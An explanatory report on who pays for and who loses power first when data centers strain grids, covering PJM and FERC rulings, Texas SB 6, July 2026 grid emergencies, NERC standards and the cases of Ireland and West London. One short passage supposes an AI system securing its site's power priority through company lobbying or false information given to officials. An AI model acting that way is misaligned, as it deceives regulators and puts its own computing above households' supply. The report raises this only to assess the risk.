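Many utilities now have large-load tariffs, which are special terms for customers such as data centers. They commonly require a long contract and a minimum payment, so that other customers don't have to pay for a power line built for a data center that uses less electricity than it promised. The tariff that Ohio's regulator approved for AEP Ohio in 2025 requires large new data centers to pay for at least 85% of the electricity they say they need, even if they use less, for up to 12 years.

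A tariff like this deals with the cost of local equipment, but it can't stop a data center from raising the capacity price across 13 states. Industrial Info Resources notes that the effect on each class of customer depends on local utilities and state commissions, because PJM operates only in the wholesale market. A local tariff can also fail to cover the cost of long-distance lines. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel's *OPC asks federal regulators to expand and clarify 'show cause' order* describes a 2026 FERC filing in which consumer advocates argued that PJM's existing rules guarantee that households will pay some of the transmission costs that data centers cause.

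On March 4, 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House to protect consumers from price increases caused by their data centers. Joseph Bowring, the president of Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that the companies can't keep this promise under PJM's current rules. A data center could pay its full share of capacity costs and still raise the price everyone else pays. His solution is for data centers to contract for their own generation or buy capacity in a separate auction. Monitoring Analytics (2026) proposed 15-year contracts for that auction, which would give new plants a more secure income and keep uncertain data center forecasts out of the main market.

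PJM instead planned a one-time emergency purchase, called the Reliability Backstop, to fill the July shortfall. The White House and the region's governors had already agreed in January that data centers should bear such costs. But PJM can't bill individual data centers, because states control retail rates. Its original plan would assign costs to each utility zone according to forecast growth. If a state did nothing, all suppliers in the zone, including those that serve households, would share the zone's costs. Boswall and colleagues put the maximum liability at about $21 billion for contracts lasting until 2043.

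FERC approved only part of the plan in September, citing concerns about who would pay (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*). On October 29, PJM filed a revised version with new rules for dividing costs, and it hopes to start the purchase on March 1, 2027 (PJM, 2026). In November, state consumer advocates and the market monitor asked PJM to postpone its December capacity auction until it removes data centers from the demand forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

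The PJM Legislators Collaborative, a group of state lawmakers, wants PJM to exclude large loads from the auction until they bring their own new capacity. The group argues that, until then, PJM should be able to interrupt their power before anyone else's.

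## Rules on who loses power first

Few US laws give households priority over data centers when electricity runs short. Who loses power first depends mostly on grid operators' manuals, utilities' load-shedding plans and each customer's service terms. Texas has changed its rules for data centers by statute, and PJM tried to change its own through a federal filing.

### How a cut reaches individual customers

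When a grid operator orders load shedding, it divides the cut among utilities, which choose the customers to disconnect. ERCOT, for example, assigns each Texas utility a part of the cut in proportion to its past peak demand. The utility then cuts power by opening switches on distribution circuits, the local lines that run from a substation through a neighborhood. After a set time, it reconnects those circuits and disconnects others, so the outage rotates.

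Circuits that serve hospitals and other critical users stay out of the rotation, so the homes that share a circuit with a hospital keep their power too. Utilities also hold back some circuits with automatic relays, which they would need if the frequency suddenly fell. Everyone else bears the whole cut:

share of rotating customers without power = ordered cut / (total demand − demand outside the rotation).

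A large data center usually connects directly to the high-voltage transmission network, through a substation that serves no other customer. Rotating outages of neighborhood circuits therefore miss it unless a state rule, a contract or the utility's own plan includes it. The data center has no general legal right to stay on, and the utility can physically disconnect it. Disconnecting a 300 MW site would at once free the power that 75,000 Texas homes use at peak demand, assuming 250 homes per megawatt.

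A hypothetical utility shows how much this matters. Its customers draw 5,000 MW, of which 1,500 MW goes to data centers on the transmission network and 1,000 MW to protected circuits. The grid operator orders the utility to cut demand by 10%, or 500 MW.

| Treatment of data centers | Cut from data centers | Cut from ordinary circuits | Ordinary customers without power at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
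| Outside the rotation | 0 | 500 MW | 20% |
| Cut in the same proportion as ordinary customers | about 190 MW | about 310 MW | 12.5% |
| Cut before anyone else | 500 MW | 0 | 0 |

Without the data centers, a 10% cut would be 350 MW, and 14% of ordinary customers would have no power at any given time. Data centers outside the rotation raise that to 20%, because they increase the utility's share of the cut but take none of it.

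### Texas Senate Bill 6

Texas passed Senate Bill 6 in June 2025. It applies to sites with a demand of 75 MW or more, and the state's Public Utility Commission can lower that threshold. A site that connects after December 31, 2025, must accept curtailment when ERCOT orders load shedding, and the necessary equipment must be installed before it connects. A utility can then reduce the site's load even if the people or software running the computers don't cooperate.

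The law exempts critical natural gas facilities, which supply fuel to power plants. It also exempts critical industrial customers, defined as plants where losing power would create dangerous or life-threatening conditions on site. An ordinary data center would probably not meet that definition. The law doesn't change the position of sites that connected before the cutoff, so its effect will grow as new ones open.

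Senate Bill 6 lets utilities cut power to new data centers, but it does not clearly require them to make all of those cuts before disconnecting any homes. A utility could comply while splitting the cuts between data centers and neighborhoods. In the invented example, that would leave 12.5% of ordinary customers without power instead of none.

Large customers must disclose backup generators that can cover at least half of their demand but can't send power to the grid. In an emergency, after using nearly all the reserves and other services it buys in the market, ERCOT can direct these customers to run their generators or reduce their load. The law also creates a voluntary program in which ERCOT pays large customers to cut their use when it expects an emergency.

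The law also requires the commission to review deals in which a data center would take power directly from an existing plant. The commission can attach conditions, such as making the plant's output available to the grid when supply is short. Without a review, a private contract could remove a plant from the common supply before any emergency began.

The statute leaves many details to the commission and ERCOT. The commission split the work into several rulemaking projects, including ones on connection standards, demand forecasts, deals with existing plants and the voluntary program. These rules determine how much notice a site receives and how utilities carry out the cuts, so households' protection depends on them as well as on the statute.

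### PJM's plan to cut new data centers first

PJM proposed a stricter ranking on August 13, 2026. Under its Interim Resource Adequacy Service, a data center could connect before anyone had built enough supply for it. In return, it would use less grid power before PJM called on the customers it pays for demand response.

According to Power Magazine's *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen*, PJM would first run all available generation, rely on customers who cut their demand in response to prices, and curtail non-firm exports and transmission service. If reserves were still too low, it would curtail the new data centers. PJM's *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026) places this step at Energy Emergency Alert (EEA) 1, and places the emergency use of backup generators and load shedding at EEA 3.

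The plan covered sites with a peak demand of at least 50 MW, counting connected buildings within a one-mile radius. The board's outline, PJM's *CIFP Framework for Service During Periods of Insufficient Resource Adequacy* (2026), treats all demand not in service by June 1, 2027, as new. If a 30 MW site later grew to 60 MW, the rule would apply to the added 30 MW. Data center demand in service by that date, including most of the 8,200 MW that utilities recorded in July 2025, would keep its existing place in the order of power cuts.

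Each year PJM would calculate how much demand it could cut early:

early cuts available = the smaller of the capacity shortage and (new large load − new supply credited to it).

The capacity auction for 2027/28, the first year of the plan, left PJM 6,623 MW short. Suppose new data centers without their own supply totaled 10,000 MW. PJM could call on about 66% of that demand to cut back, so a zone with 4,000 MW of it would be responsible for about 2,650 MW of cuts (ignoring a conversion between two measures of capacity). If these data centers totaled only 5,000 MW, PJM could call on all of it, and other measures would have to cover the remaining 1,623 MW.

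These amounts were upper limits. Christopher Pilong, PJM's senior director of operations planning, told FERC that PJM would make cuts only when grid conditions required them. PJM would then tell each utility how many megawatts to cut, and the utility would have 10 minutes to do so. A site with backup generators could keep computing if it moved its load off the grid and other rules allowed it to run the generators.

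A data center could avoid early cuts by bringing new capacity, such as a new power plant, an upgrade to an existing one or newly enrolled demand response. Delaying a plant's retirement wouldn't count. The supplier generally had to offer the capacity in PJM's auctions for ten years and accept whatever price they set. Until the new plant was running, the data center could still be cut early.

This exemption had a weakness. If the new plant broke down during an emergency, its owner could face penalties, but the data center would keep its protection and might go on drawing power while the plant produced none. The plant could also be in a different part of PJM, although PJM argues that its planning of power lines would ensure that electricity could reach customers, and states could add their own rules on location.

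Other customers would also have paid data centers for the early cuts. PJM proposed a maximum payment equal to half the penalty rate for power plants that fail to perform in an emergency. Local utilities would have collected the money from customers who benefited, and state regulators would have decided how to divide the cost. A data center could have waived the payment. Households would have been less likely to lose power but might have paid new data centers for that protection.

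To reduce new data centers' effect on capacity prices, PJM wanted to exclude those without their own supply from the demand it used in capacity auctions, starting with the auction for 2029/30. The exclusion would have applied only to growth beyond the previous auction's forecast, and these data centers would still have bought energy in the same market as everyone else.

### Why FERC rejected most of it

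FERC rejected most of PJM's plan for connecting large loads on October 9, 2026. Howland (2026) reports in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* that FERC objected that the plan intruded on states' authority and appeared to be discriminatory.

The first objection comes from the division of authority between the federal government and the states. FERC regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales of electricity, while states regulate most sales to final customers. A data center that buys power through its local utility is therefore usually a retail customer, even if it uses as much electricity as a city. *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage* (Gayed, 2026), an investor newsletter, quotes FERC's finding that parts of the plan would "dictate which retail customers taking retail service will be curtailed".

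PJM had tried to avoid this problem by assigning megawatts to zones instead of to named customers. The American Public Power Association describes the plan as "intentionally designed to avoid conflicts with state authority", because states and local utilities would still control retail load-reduction plans and costs. But PJM's rules also determined which kind of customer was subject to the cuts. If only new data centers without their own supply can count toward a zone's quota, the state has little choice about which customers lose power.

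Federal law also forbids undue discrimination, or treating customers in similar positions differently without a good reason. PJM's plan would have treated a 60 MW site that opened in May 2027 better than an identical site that opened in July. PJM could answer that the later site adds to an existing shortage. But both sites put the same strain on the grid during an emergency, so a rule based on opening dates needs more justification than one based on demand.

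According to Gayed, FERC kept two parts of the plan: the 50 MW definition of a large load and a registry of such sites, effective October 12. Marcellus Drilling News' *Strike Two* (2026) also reports that FERC kept two small pieces. PJM proposed that the registry record each site's size, location, opening date and backup generation. States and utilities would need this information to write their own curtailment rules.

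The decision left the issue largely to the states, as SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026) notes. Any state could still require its utilities to cut power to data centers before homes. But the states in PJM may choose different rules, and a state that wants to attract data centers has a reason to offer them secure power, even if that worsens a shortage for its neighbors. PJM can also file a revised plan.

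### FERC's other orders on large loads

On March 23, 2026, FERC denied a complaint from PJM's market monitor, which had asked it to establish that PJM could refuse to connect large loads it couldn't serve reliably. The monitor defined reliable service as requiring both enough power lines and enough generating capacity. RTO Insider reports that FERC was already considering the issues in other proceedings and expected more proposals from PJM, including one to curtail large loads when the grid was under strain.

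FERC denied the complaint partly on procedural grounds and did not endorse unlimited connections. The New York State Reliability Council's summary, NYSRC (2026), quotes FERC as saying its decision was "unrelated to the gravity of the issues" in the complaint. For the time being, though, PJM lacked clear authority to turn a new data center away on the grounds that there were too few power plants.

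On June 18, FERC opened proceedings against the six regional grid operators under its authority. These are PJM and the operators for the Midwest, the central plains, California, New England and New York (FERC, 2026). Most of the Texas grid lies outside FERC's authority, which is one reason Texas could write its own rules. The law firm White & Case notes that FERC left a separate rulemaking open for regions without a regional operator.

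FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) found that PJM's existing rules appeared to be unjust, unreasonable or discriminatory. FERC gave PJM and its transmission owners 60 days to defend the rules or propose changes on four matters:

- how utilities apply for service to a large load, and how PJM studies and manages it;
- who pays for new lines, and how to keep those costs from shifting to others;
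- what service to offer large loads that are willing to limit their use of the grid;
- what terms apply to power plants that serve a large load nearby or at the same site.

FERC also demanded a report within 30 days on how PJM would ensure enough generation for existing and new large loads. The commission said reforms should not disrupt existing commercial arrangements. This gives companies more certainty, but it may also let data centers with signed agreements keep terms that later applicants can't get.

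The grid operators filed proposals on November 16, about three months after the original deadline. Howland (2026) reports in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* that PJM proposed a single one-year review of requests from both large loads and power plants. Other operators focused on flexible demand, rules for customers that bring their own capacity, and clearer information about costs. A joint review could show earlier that a region lacks the power plants to serve new sites, but it would not by itself give households priority in an emergency.

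FERC has been more willing to approve a lower priority when the customer chooses it. In December 2025 it ordered new kinds of transmission service in PJM for data centers that share a site with a power plant. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* explains that one is available only when the grid has capacity to spare, and PJM can curtail it before firm service. Another lets a customer reserve a fixed amount of grid power, with penalties for taking more. The National Law Review reports that FERC addressed requests to reconsider these services, along with PJM's proposed terms, in a June 2026 order.

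A data center has good reason to choose such a service if it can connect years sooner and rarely has to cut its use. But offering the service doesn't protect households from a data center that insists on firm service. In a wide shortage, both homes and data centers can be firm customers, and somebody still has to decide which of them lose power.

### Emergency orders for backup generators

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act allows the Energy Secretary to order temporary changes in how companies generate and deliver electricity during an emergency. In 2026 the Department of Energy used this power to let PJM direct data centers to switch to their backup generators as a last resort.

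Air-quality permits often limit how long diesel generators can run, but under the statute a company doesn't violate environmental law by following an emergency order. People who live near the generators may breathe more exhaust as a result, so the order moves part of the burden from customers across the region to the data center's neighbors.

Even with an order in force, PJM takes this step only at EEA 3. Its rejected plan would have required new data centers to act much earlier and sites without generators to reduce their computing.

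An order that conflicts with environmental law can last at most 90 days, and it can be as short as a storm or heat wave. The department can renew it for up to 90 days at a time if the emergency continues. The statute requires the department to limit such an order to the hours in which it is needed and to reduce environmental harm as far as practicable. The orders are useful in a crisis, but these limits make them a poor substitute for a permanent rule. PJM can't use this step unless an order is in force when supply runs short. It came close to using it in July 2026.

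### Rules in Britain and South Africa

The British government's plan for a long shortage is the Electricity Supply Emergency Code. It divides customers into 18 lettered blocks. Utilities disconnect blocks for three hours at a time on a published schedule, and disconnect more blocks at once as the shortage grows. If the blocks are equal in size, each provides about 5.6% of the available reduction.

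Sites that provide essential services, such as major hospitals, can apply for protection from these cuts if the utility can keep them on without also supplying everyone nearby. In September 2024 the British government designated data centers as critical national infrastructure. That status does not itself protect them under the code, but it strengthens the argument that some of them should stay on.

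South Africa has more experience with rotating outages. Its national standard for load shedding, NRS 048-9, lets large customers with dedicated supplies reduce their demand by a set share instead of losing all power in rotation. The share rises as the shortage worsens. A mine or factory can then keep its most important equipment running.

A similar rule could suit AI data centers, since many can slow some jobs without stopping others. It would also cover sites on the transmission network, which a neighborhood rotation leaves out. But sharing a cut protects people less than cutting data centers first. Ireland acts earlier, by attaching conditions to new data centers' grid connections.

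### How easily the priority could change

Hospitals and emergency services have the clearest protection from power cuts. Ordinary homes have less, since most load-shedding plans expect them to lose power in rotation. Texas law now exposes new data centers to the same cuts, and voluntary contracts can give a data center a lower priority than homes. In the PJM grid region, no federal rule requires data centers as a group to lose power first, and having them switch to generators as a last resort depends on a temporary order.

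None of these rules limits the effect of data centers on prices. PJM's plan to keep new data centers out of its capacity forecast failed, as did its plan to curtail them.

| Rule | Who can change it | Main constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Utility's load-shedding plan | The utility | Oversight by the state, and the grid operator's requirements |
| Texas Senate Bill 6 | The Texas legislature, which next meets in regular session in January 2027 | A vote in both chambers |
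| PJM's federal rules | PJM, with FERC's approval | State authority over retail customers and the ban on undue discrimination |
| Emergency order for backup generators | The Energy Secretary | An emergency must exist, and each period is limited to 90 days |

The emergency order is the easiest to change, because the Secretary can issue one without a hearing and let it expire without a vote. The statute refers to meeting the emergency and serving the public interest, and doesn't give homes priority over data centers. A Secretary who considered a data center vital to national defense might try to use the same authority to keep it supplied, although a court could reject that interpretation.

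If regulators classified a data center as critical, utilities might protect its power supply instead of cutting it. Reclassification could be as effective as a new law, and fewer people would notice it. It could be justified if the site runs hospital records or emergency communications. But the same building may also train AI models, and protecting the whole site would protect that work too. Regulators could avoid this by protecting only as much power as the essential service needs.

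An AI system would have no legal authority to make any of these changes itself. It would need a company to lobby for them, or officials to accept false information about a site. When registries are accurate and the utility controls the switches, a site's priority and its enforcement depend less on what the site's operator reports.

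## Grid emergencies on record

Record demand and unusually many power plant failures severely tested PJM's shortage procedures on July 2, 2026, but PJM did not black out any customers. Twenty days later, it suddenly had too much power when data centers in Virginia stopped drawing about 3,800 MW.

### July 2, 2026, hour by hour

PJM had a week's warning of the heat, and on June 25 it asked owners to bring plants and lines back from maintenance by July 3, according to the American Public Power Association. Dajewski (2026) told PJM's members in *June Hot Weather Operations* that the region's average temperature, weighted by electricity demand, reached a record 97°F on July 2. *Hot Weather Operations and Load Management Events, July 2-3* (Baker, 2026) lists the times when PJM called for demand response.

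| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:30 a.m. | PJM calls customers who need two hours' notice |
| 12:30 p.m. | PJM calls customers who need one hour, and both groups start cutting at 1:30 |
| 3:45 p.m. | PJM calls 30-minute customers in its eastern zones |
| 4:45 p.m. | PJM calls the remaining 30-minute customers |
| 5:00 p.m. | PJM calls customers whose generators may run only at EEA 2 or above |
| 5:36 p.m. | PJM tells all enrolled customers in the Baltimore, Washington and Dominion zones to cut immediately |
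| 5:55 p.m. | Metered demand peaks at 162,713 MW |
| 9:00 to 9:30 p.m. | PJM releases the customers |

PJM estimates that demand would have reached 168,158 MW without demand response, and it counts that figure as the record. The 6,113 MW reduction it reports for that day is what the companies managing these customers expected to deliver. Meter data were not due until September.

Power plant failures offset most of the relief. At the peak, 18,363 MW of generation was out of service, about 5,600 MW more than the 12,800 MW Hanson gives as normal for the season. That excess was almost as large as the expected demand response.

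As solar output faded after the peak, demand not met by wind and solar rose from 148,990 MW at 5:55 p.m. to 153,498 MW, which kept other plants under strain. PJM cut exports to its neighbors during the heat wave. Under a federal order, 94 generating units ran for a combined 1,107 hours beyond the limits in their environmental permits.

Supply was tightest in an area that included Northern Virginia and its cluster of data centers. PJM had to limit the power flowing into the Baltimore, Washington and Dominion zones to keep voltage stable, so spare plants farther west could only partly help. That evening it warned utilities there to prepare to move data centers to backup generators, but it never had to order the move.

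People and data centers therefore both kept their supply on a very tight grid, though data centers added to the strain. PJM now serves about 10 GW of large computing sites, according to *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026), an article on its news site, PJM Inside Lines. If they were drawing that much on July 2, demand without them would have peaked at about 158,000 MW, well below the previous record of 165,563 MW from 2006. Much of the burden of keeping everyone connected fell on customers paid to cut their use, neighboring grids and people living near the generators.

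The events of that day don't show whether data centers would have followed an order to switch, or how smoothly they could have done so. The emergency also came with days of notice, unlike a sudden failure.

A second heat wave in mid-July was easier. Demand reached 159,021 MW, and PJM stayed at EEA 1 and could export a steady 6 GW to the Midwest. But PJM returned to emergency procedures on October 12–14, when unseasonable heat arrived while many plants and lines were out for maintenance. Christopher Pilong of PJM told FERC that this would not have happened two or three years earlier and compared the constant demand of data centers to "a rising sea level", according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, FERC Focus on Large Load Challenges at Tech Conference* (2026).

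### Texas in February 2021

During a severe winter storm in Texas, ERCOT ran out of other measures and began ordering utilities to cut customers off shortly after 1 a.m. on February 15, 2021. At the worst point it had ordered cuts of 20,000 MW, the largest controlled load shedding in US history. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days, according to the joint inquiry by FERC, NERC and NERC's regional bodies. Other accounts give 4.5 million as the number of homes and businesses, which would mean more than 10 million people. The state health department attributed 246 deaths to the storm, most of them from exposure to cold, but the power cuts did not cause all of them.

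Without the cuts, the whole Texas grid might have collapsed. Frequency fell to about 59.3 cycles a second and stayed below 59.4 for more than four minutes. After nine minutes below that level, more generators could have disconnected to avoid damage. Restoring the grid after a collapse could have taken weeks.

Rotation failed because the cuts were too large. If a utility shares them evenly,

hours without power per day = 24 × ordered cut / demand on circuits available for rotation.

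Suppose the circuits a utility can switch off draw 1,000 MW. If it must cut 250 MW, it can rotate the outage so that each customer on those circuits loses power for six hours a day. If it must cut 1,000 MW, it has to keep all of them off, and the same homes stay dark. Many Texas utilities were close to that point after setting aside their protected circuits, so some homes kept their heat while others nearby had none for days.

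Plant and fuel failures caused the shortage, not computing load. An average of about 34,000 MW of generation was unavailable in ERCOT for more than two days. Across Texas and neighboring states, the inquiry traced three-quarters of the failures to freezing equipment or fuel problems. Utilities made the shortage worse when they cut power to gas facilities whose owners had not registered them as critical, which reduced the fuel reaching power plants. In February 2024, FERC approved two cold-weather standards that grew out of the inquiry, as Troutman Energy Report's *NERC News* explains.

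Large loads operating in Texas in March 2026 totaled 3.9 GW, about a ninth of the generation missing in 2021. Data centers drawing that much power could not have caused such a disaster alone, but they could have made it worse. If another 10 GW of data centers had kept running through the storm, ERCOT would have had to cut about 30 GW instead of 20 GW, all of it from other customers. Senate Bill 6 requires new sites to have switches meant to prevent this.

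### When data centers leave all at once

A load transfer event happens when many data centers switch to backup power at once, suddenly removing their demand from the grid. The largest in PJM's history began at 7:56 a.m. on July 22, 2026, on a 230-kilovolt (kV) transmission line in Northern Virginia. Dominion attributed it to badly tightened bolts in preliminary findings that accompany Wharton (2026), *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*. A connection overheated and a conductor pulled free, causing a short circuit.

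Protective equipment disconnected the line within three cycles, or a twentieth of a second, as designed. It then reconnected the line several times, because many faults, such as those caused by lightning, clear by themselves. This one had not, so the equipment disconnected the line again each time.

By Dominion's count, 2,970 MW of data centers left the grid about 24 seconds after the first fault, and another 1,099 MW followed about a minute later. PJM puts the total slightly lower, at about 3,800 MW, or 3.8% of its demand at the time.

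Frequency rose because turbines keep turning fuel or steam into motion at the same rate for a few seconds after demand disappears, and the surplus energy makes them spin faster. The Virginia loss raised the frequency only 0.15% above normal, to 60.092 cycles a second, because generators across the eastern half of North America shared the surplus.

Voltage is a more local problem. Heavy current lowers the voltage along a power line, so utilities switch on devices called capacitors to raise it. If the current then falls suddenly, the capacitors push the voltage too high. On July 22, the first wave of disconnections raised the voltage enough to cause the second.

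PJM told power plants to produce less and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes. NERC's standard allows 30. Dominion disconnected capacitors and switched on equipment that lowers voltage, while nearby generators helped automatically. The data centers returned within half an hour.

### Why a brief fault can remove thousands of megawatts

NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes a similar event on July 10, 2024. A failed lightning arrester caused six short circuits on a 230 kV line in 82 seconds, and the utility's equipment cleared each one in less than a tenth of a second. The data centers' own equipment switched them to backup power to protect the computers; no utility disconnected them.

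Many data centers have batteries that take over when voltage dips and return the computers to grid power as soon as it recovers. Others use a spinning flywheel and a diesel engine, and staff usually have to switch these sites back by hand. Some sites also count the dips and, after a set number, typically three within a minute, move to backup power until somebody reconnects them. In 2024, about 1,260 MW of demand disconnected at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, and did not return for hours.

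The 2026 sequence looks similar, since the first large loss again followed several attempts to reconnect the line. But PJM describes the sites' sensitivity to voltage only as the likely cause, and Dominion had not finished its formal analysis when it presented its findings.

| | July 10, 2024 | February 17, 2025 | July 22, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand lost | about 1,500 MW | about 1,500 MW | about 3,800 MW |
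| Highest frequency | 60.047 | not given | 60.092 |
| Return to the grid | most of it after hours | not given | within 30 minutes |

The 2025 figure comes from PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event*. Utility Dive reports that NERC counted 1.8 GW for what appears to be the same event. According to the American Public Power Association, NERC also found two losses of data center load of more than 1,000 MW in 2025 and many of more than 100 MW, so the table shows only the three largest known cases in PJM.

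PJM's Emanuel Bernabeu blamed the data centers for "disconnecting too early" when the utility's equipment had worked properly. Shalin Savalia, who designs power systems at Amazon Web Services but was giving his own views, spreads the responsibility more widely in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*. He argues that each site's settings made sense on their own, but that companies copied the same designs from campus to campus and nobody coordinated them with how utilities reconnect lines. He wants data centers to abandon the counting schemes, and utilities to publish their reconnection practices so that engineers can design around them. NERC's account of 2024 supports him on the lack of coordination but doesn't settle who should pay to fix it. He concedes that some existing sites may lack the equipment to stay connected.

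The July 22 event is also relevant to the instruction PJM nearly gave on July 2, because it showed that about 3,800 MW of Virginia data centers can move to backup power, at least briefly. That is more than 60% of the demand response PJM expected on the record day. A planned switch of that size would help in a shortage, but this one came without warning on a mild morning and forced operators to deal with too much power and dangerous voltages.

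### Standards for computing load

On May 4, 2026, before the July event, NERC issued its highest level of alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). The alert was only the third of its kind in NERC's history, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026). An earlier survey found that utilities and grid operators generally lacked adequate methods for handling the risks of computing load.

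The alert set out seven actions:

1. collect detailed data on how each site responds to disturbances, and model it separately from other industry;
2. study how much computing load an area can take before it becomes unstable, and how much might leave at once;
3. repeat the studies when a site grows, changes its settings or switches to a different use, such as from cryptocurrency mining to AI training;
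4. test new sites before they enter service, if possible with voltage 10% above and below normal;
5. coordinate protection settings so that sites stay connected during ordinary faults;
6. install recorders that capture what happens in a disturbance;
7. set up direct communication between control rooms and data centers.

Utilities and grid operators had to report their progress by August 3, but NERC could not penalize them for not taking the actions. The alert also did not bind data centers, which were not on NERC's register of companies subject to its standards.

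On July 16, six days before the Virginia event, FERC moved to close that gap. It ordered NERC to file enforceable standards by December 31, along with rules for registering the companies that own and run computing sites (*Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration*, 2026). The draft NERC listed for comment in August included three new standards covering connection studies and data, communication during operations, and protection settings and monitoring (NERC, 2026). The industry approved the package in a final ballot in October, according to Walton's *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (2026). It would apply to sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kV or more, up from 20 MW and 60 kV in NERC's spring draft.

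*NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM each took proposals to FERC in November. NERC's first phase does not include a ride-through requirement, which would set how large a disturbance a data center must tolerate. NERC expects to add one in 2027.

PJM's filing of November 16 would fill that gap sooner. Starting on January 16, 2027, it would require computing sites of 50 MW or more to stay connected while voltage and frequency are within set limits. New sites would have to show they comply before connecting. Unlike PJM's plan to cut new data centers first, the proposal also covers existing sites, which would have at least a year to adapt. PJM believes the July event would have had smaller effects if data centers had followed these rules. The proposal still needs FERC's approval, whereas ERCOT's ride-through rule took effect in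 Texas on August 1.

### Too much demand and unstable demand

Data centers can endanger other customers by using too much power, as on July 2, or by changing their use too abruptly, as on July 22. A shortage develops over hours, usually in extreme weather, and more power plants or planned cuts can relieve it. An abrupt change takes seconds and can happen even when supply is ample. Demand on the morning of July 22 was only about 60% of the July 2 record, so more power plants would not have prevented the event, though better settings at the data centers might have.

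NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) also cites instability from large loads whose power use swings widely within seconds, leaving operators little or no time to react. Reconnection can cause a shortage if thousands of megawatts of load return at once on an evening when reserves are already low.

None of the official accounts attributes these events to a decision by an AI system. Heat and broken power plants strained the grid on July 2, and in Virginia protective equipment followed settings engineers had chosen. PJM separately lists coordinated malicious acts as a threat. The accounts also don't separate AI from other computing, and the Virginia sites carry a large part of the world's internet traffic.

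The events show that one ordinary fault can take thousands of megawatts of data centers off the grid, and that the eastern grid could absorb a loss of 3,800 MW under that morning's conditions. They provide very little evidence about the chance of a blackout. Even if each of the three large events in PJM had a one-in-four chance of causing a blackout, there would be a 42% chance (0.75³) that none of them did.

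Future events could also be larger. PJM expects its computing load to grow by up to 30 GW by 2030, which would bring it to about 40 GW. The July event removed roughly 38% of the present 10 GW, and the same share of 40 GW would be about 15 GW. That estimate is probably too high for a single fault, because voltage dips weaken with distance and companies are building many of the new sites outside Northern Virginia.

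## Places where computing took scarce electricity

In a few places, computers have already competed with people for a limited supply of electricity. The large loads arrived for reasons that had little to do with their neighbors, such as a jump in the price of Bitcoin, so researchers can use these cases as rough natural experiments to study the effects on everyone else. Most of the computers were mining cryptocurrency or doing general data center work rather than running AI, but the grid has to supply the same power whatever a computer is doing.

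### Ireland

Data centers used 5% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2015 and 23% in 2025, according to the CSO, the national statistics office. Their consumption rose from 1,240 to 7,663 GWh a year. They now use more than urban households, which account for 18%.

Data centers don't appear to have left less electricity for other customers, whose consumption rose by 8% over the decade, from 23,360 to 25,324 GWh. Data centers accounted for 77% of the growth in total demand, but supply grew enough to serve both groups. The figures don't show whether people paid more as a result, or whether any new home or factory had to wait for a connection.

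In November 2021, the Irish regulator told the network companies to offer a data center a connection only if this was consistent with the needs of the electricity system. Data centers used 14% of the country's electricity that year. The law firm William Fry calls the result a de facto moratorium, although the regulator considered a moratorium inappropriate and contrary to government policy. The effect was greatest around Dublin, where most of the country's data centers are.

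The direction applied only to new connections, so sites that were already connected could keep adding computers. Data centers used 91% more electricity in 2025 than in 2021, although annual growth slowed from 31% in 2022 to 10% in both 2024 and 2025. A government that waits until supply is tight to restrict connections may still face years of growth from contracts already signed.

In December 2025 the regulator replaced the near-halt with conditions. New data centers can connect only if they also generate power and supply it to homes and businesses, according to The Irish Times' *New data centres must generate and supply electricity to wider market* (2025). For sites above 10 megavolt-amperes (roughly 10 megawatts), the criteria include new dispatchable generation (plants that can run on demand) on or near the site, and new renewable generation equal to at least 80% of the site's yearly use,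 according to DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026). Network companies must also consider whether the location is short of capacity. The policy covers all new applications from data centers but no other kind of customer (Arthur Cox, 2025).

For example, a 100 MW data center running nonstop uses 876 GWh a year, and it would need new renewable sources to generate 80% of that, or about 701 GWh. That would take about 267 MW of wind turbines averaging 30% of their maximum output. On a still winter evening the turbines might produce almost nothing, and only the dispatchable plant would protect other customers.

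### West London

In April 2022, developers of affordable housing told the Greater London Authority, the city's government, that they couldn't get an electricity connection until the 2030s. The authority confirmed that the problem was limited to three boroughs, Ealing, Hillingdon and Hounslow. According to a summary of a report by the engineering firm Arup, data centers and redevelopment in the area "have reserved much of the future available power capacity". Existing homes kept their supply, but people waiting to move into new ones lost out.

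The data center industry objected to being blamed, according to Computer Weekly. Arup's summary partly supports the industry, because it also names redevelopment as a cause. But Molly Strauss, the authority's head of infrastructure, attributed the capacity shortage to an influx of large-demand sites and gave data centers as the example. She also reported that the area would get relief from an upgrade to National Grid's transmission network, which was scheduled for 2037.

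The mayor has no powers over electricity networks, so the authority negotiated with the companies that run them. From spring 2023, about a year after the developers' warning, a project could go ahead if it needed less than 1 MVA of additional capacity a year and the local network had room. The Greater London Authority's *West London Electricity Capacity Constraints* (2024) describes how the companies later extended this to larger projects. A project that needs 6 MVA might receive 2 MVA in each of its first three years, as people move in. The local network company also planned to free up capacity through flexibility tenders, which pay customers to change when they use electricity.

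By March 2024, the authority knew of 12,579 homes in the three boroughs with a secured connection and 3,889 without one. The phased connections provided 10.5 MVA in total, about a tenth of what a 100 MW data center needs. This suggests that the problem was partly how capacity was allocated, since releasing a small amount early could let a lot of housing proceed.

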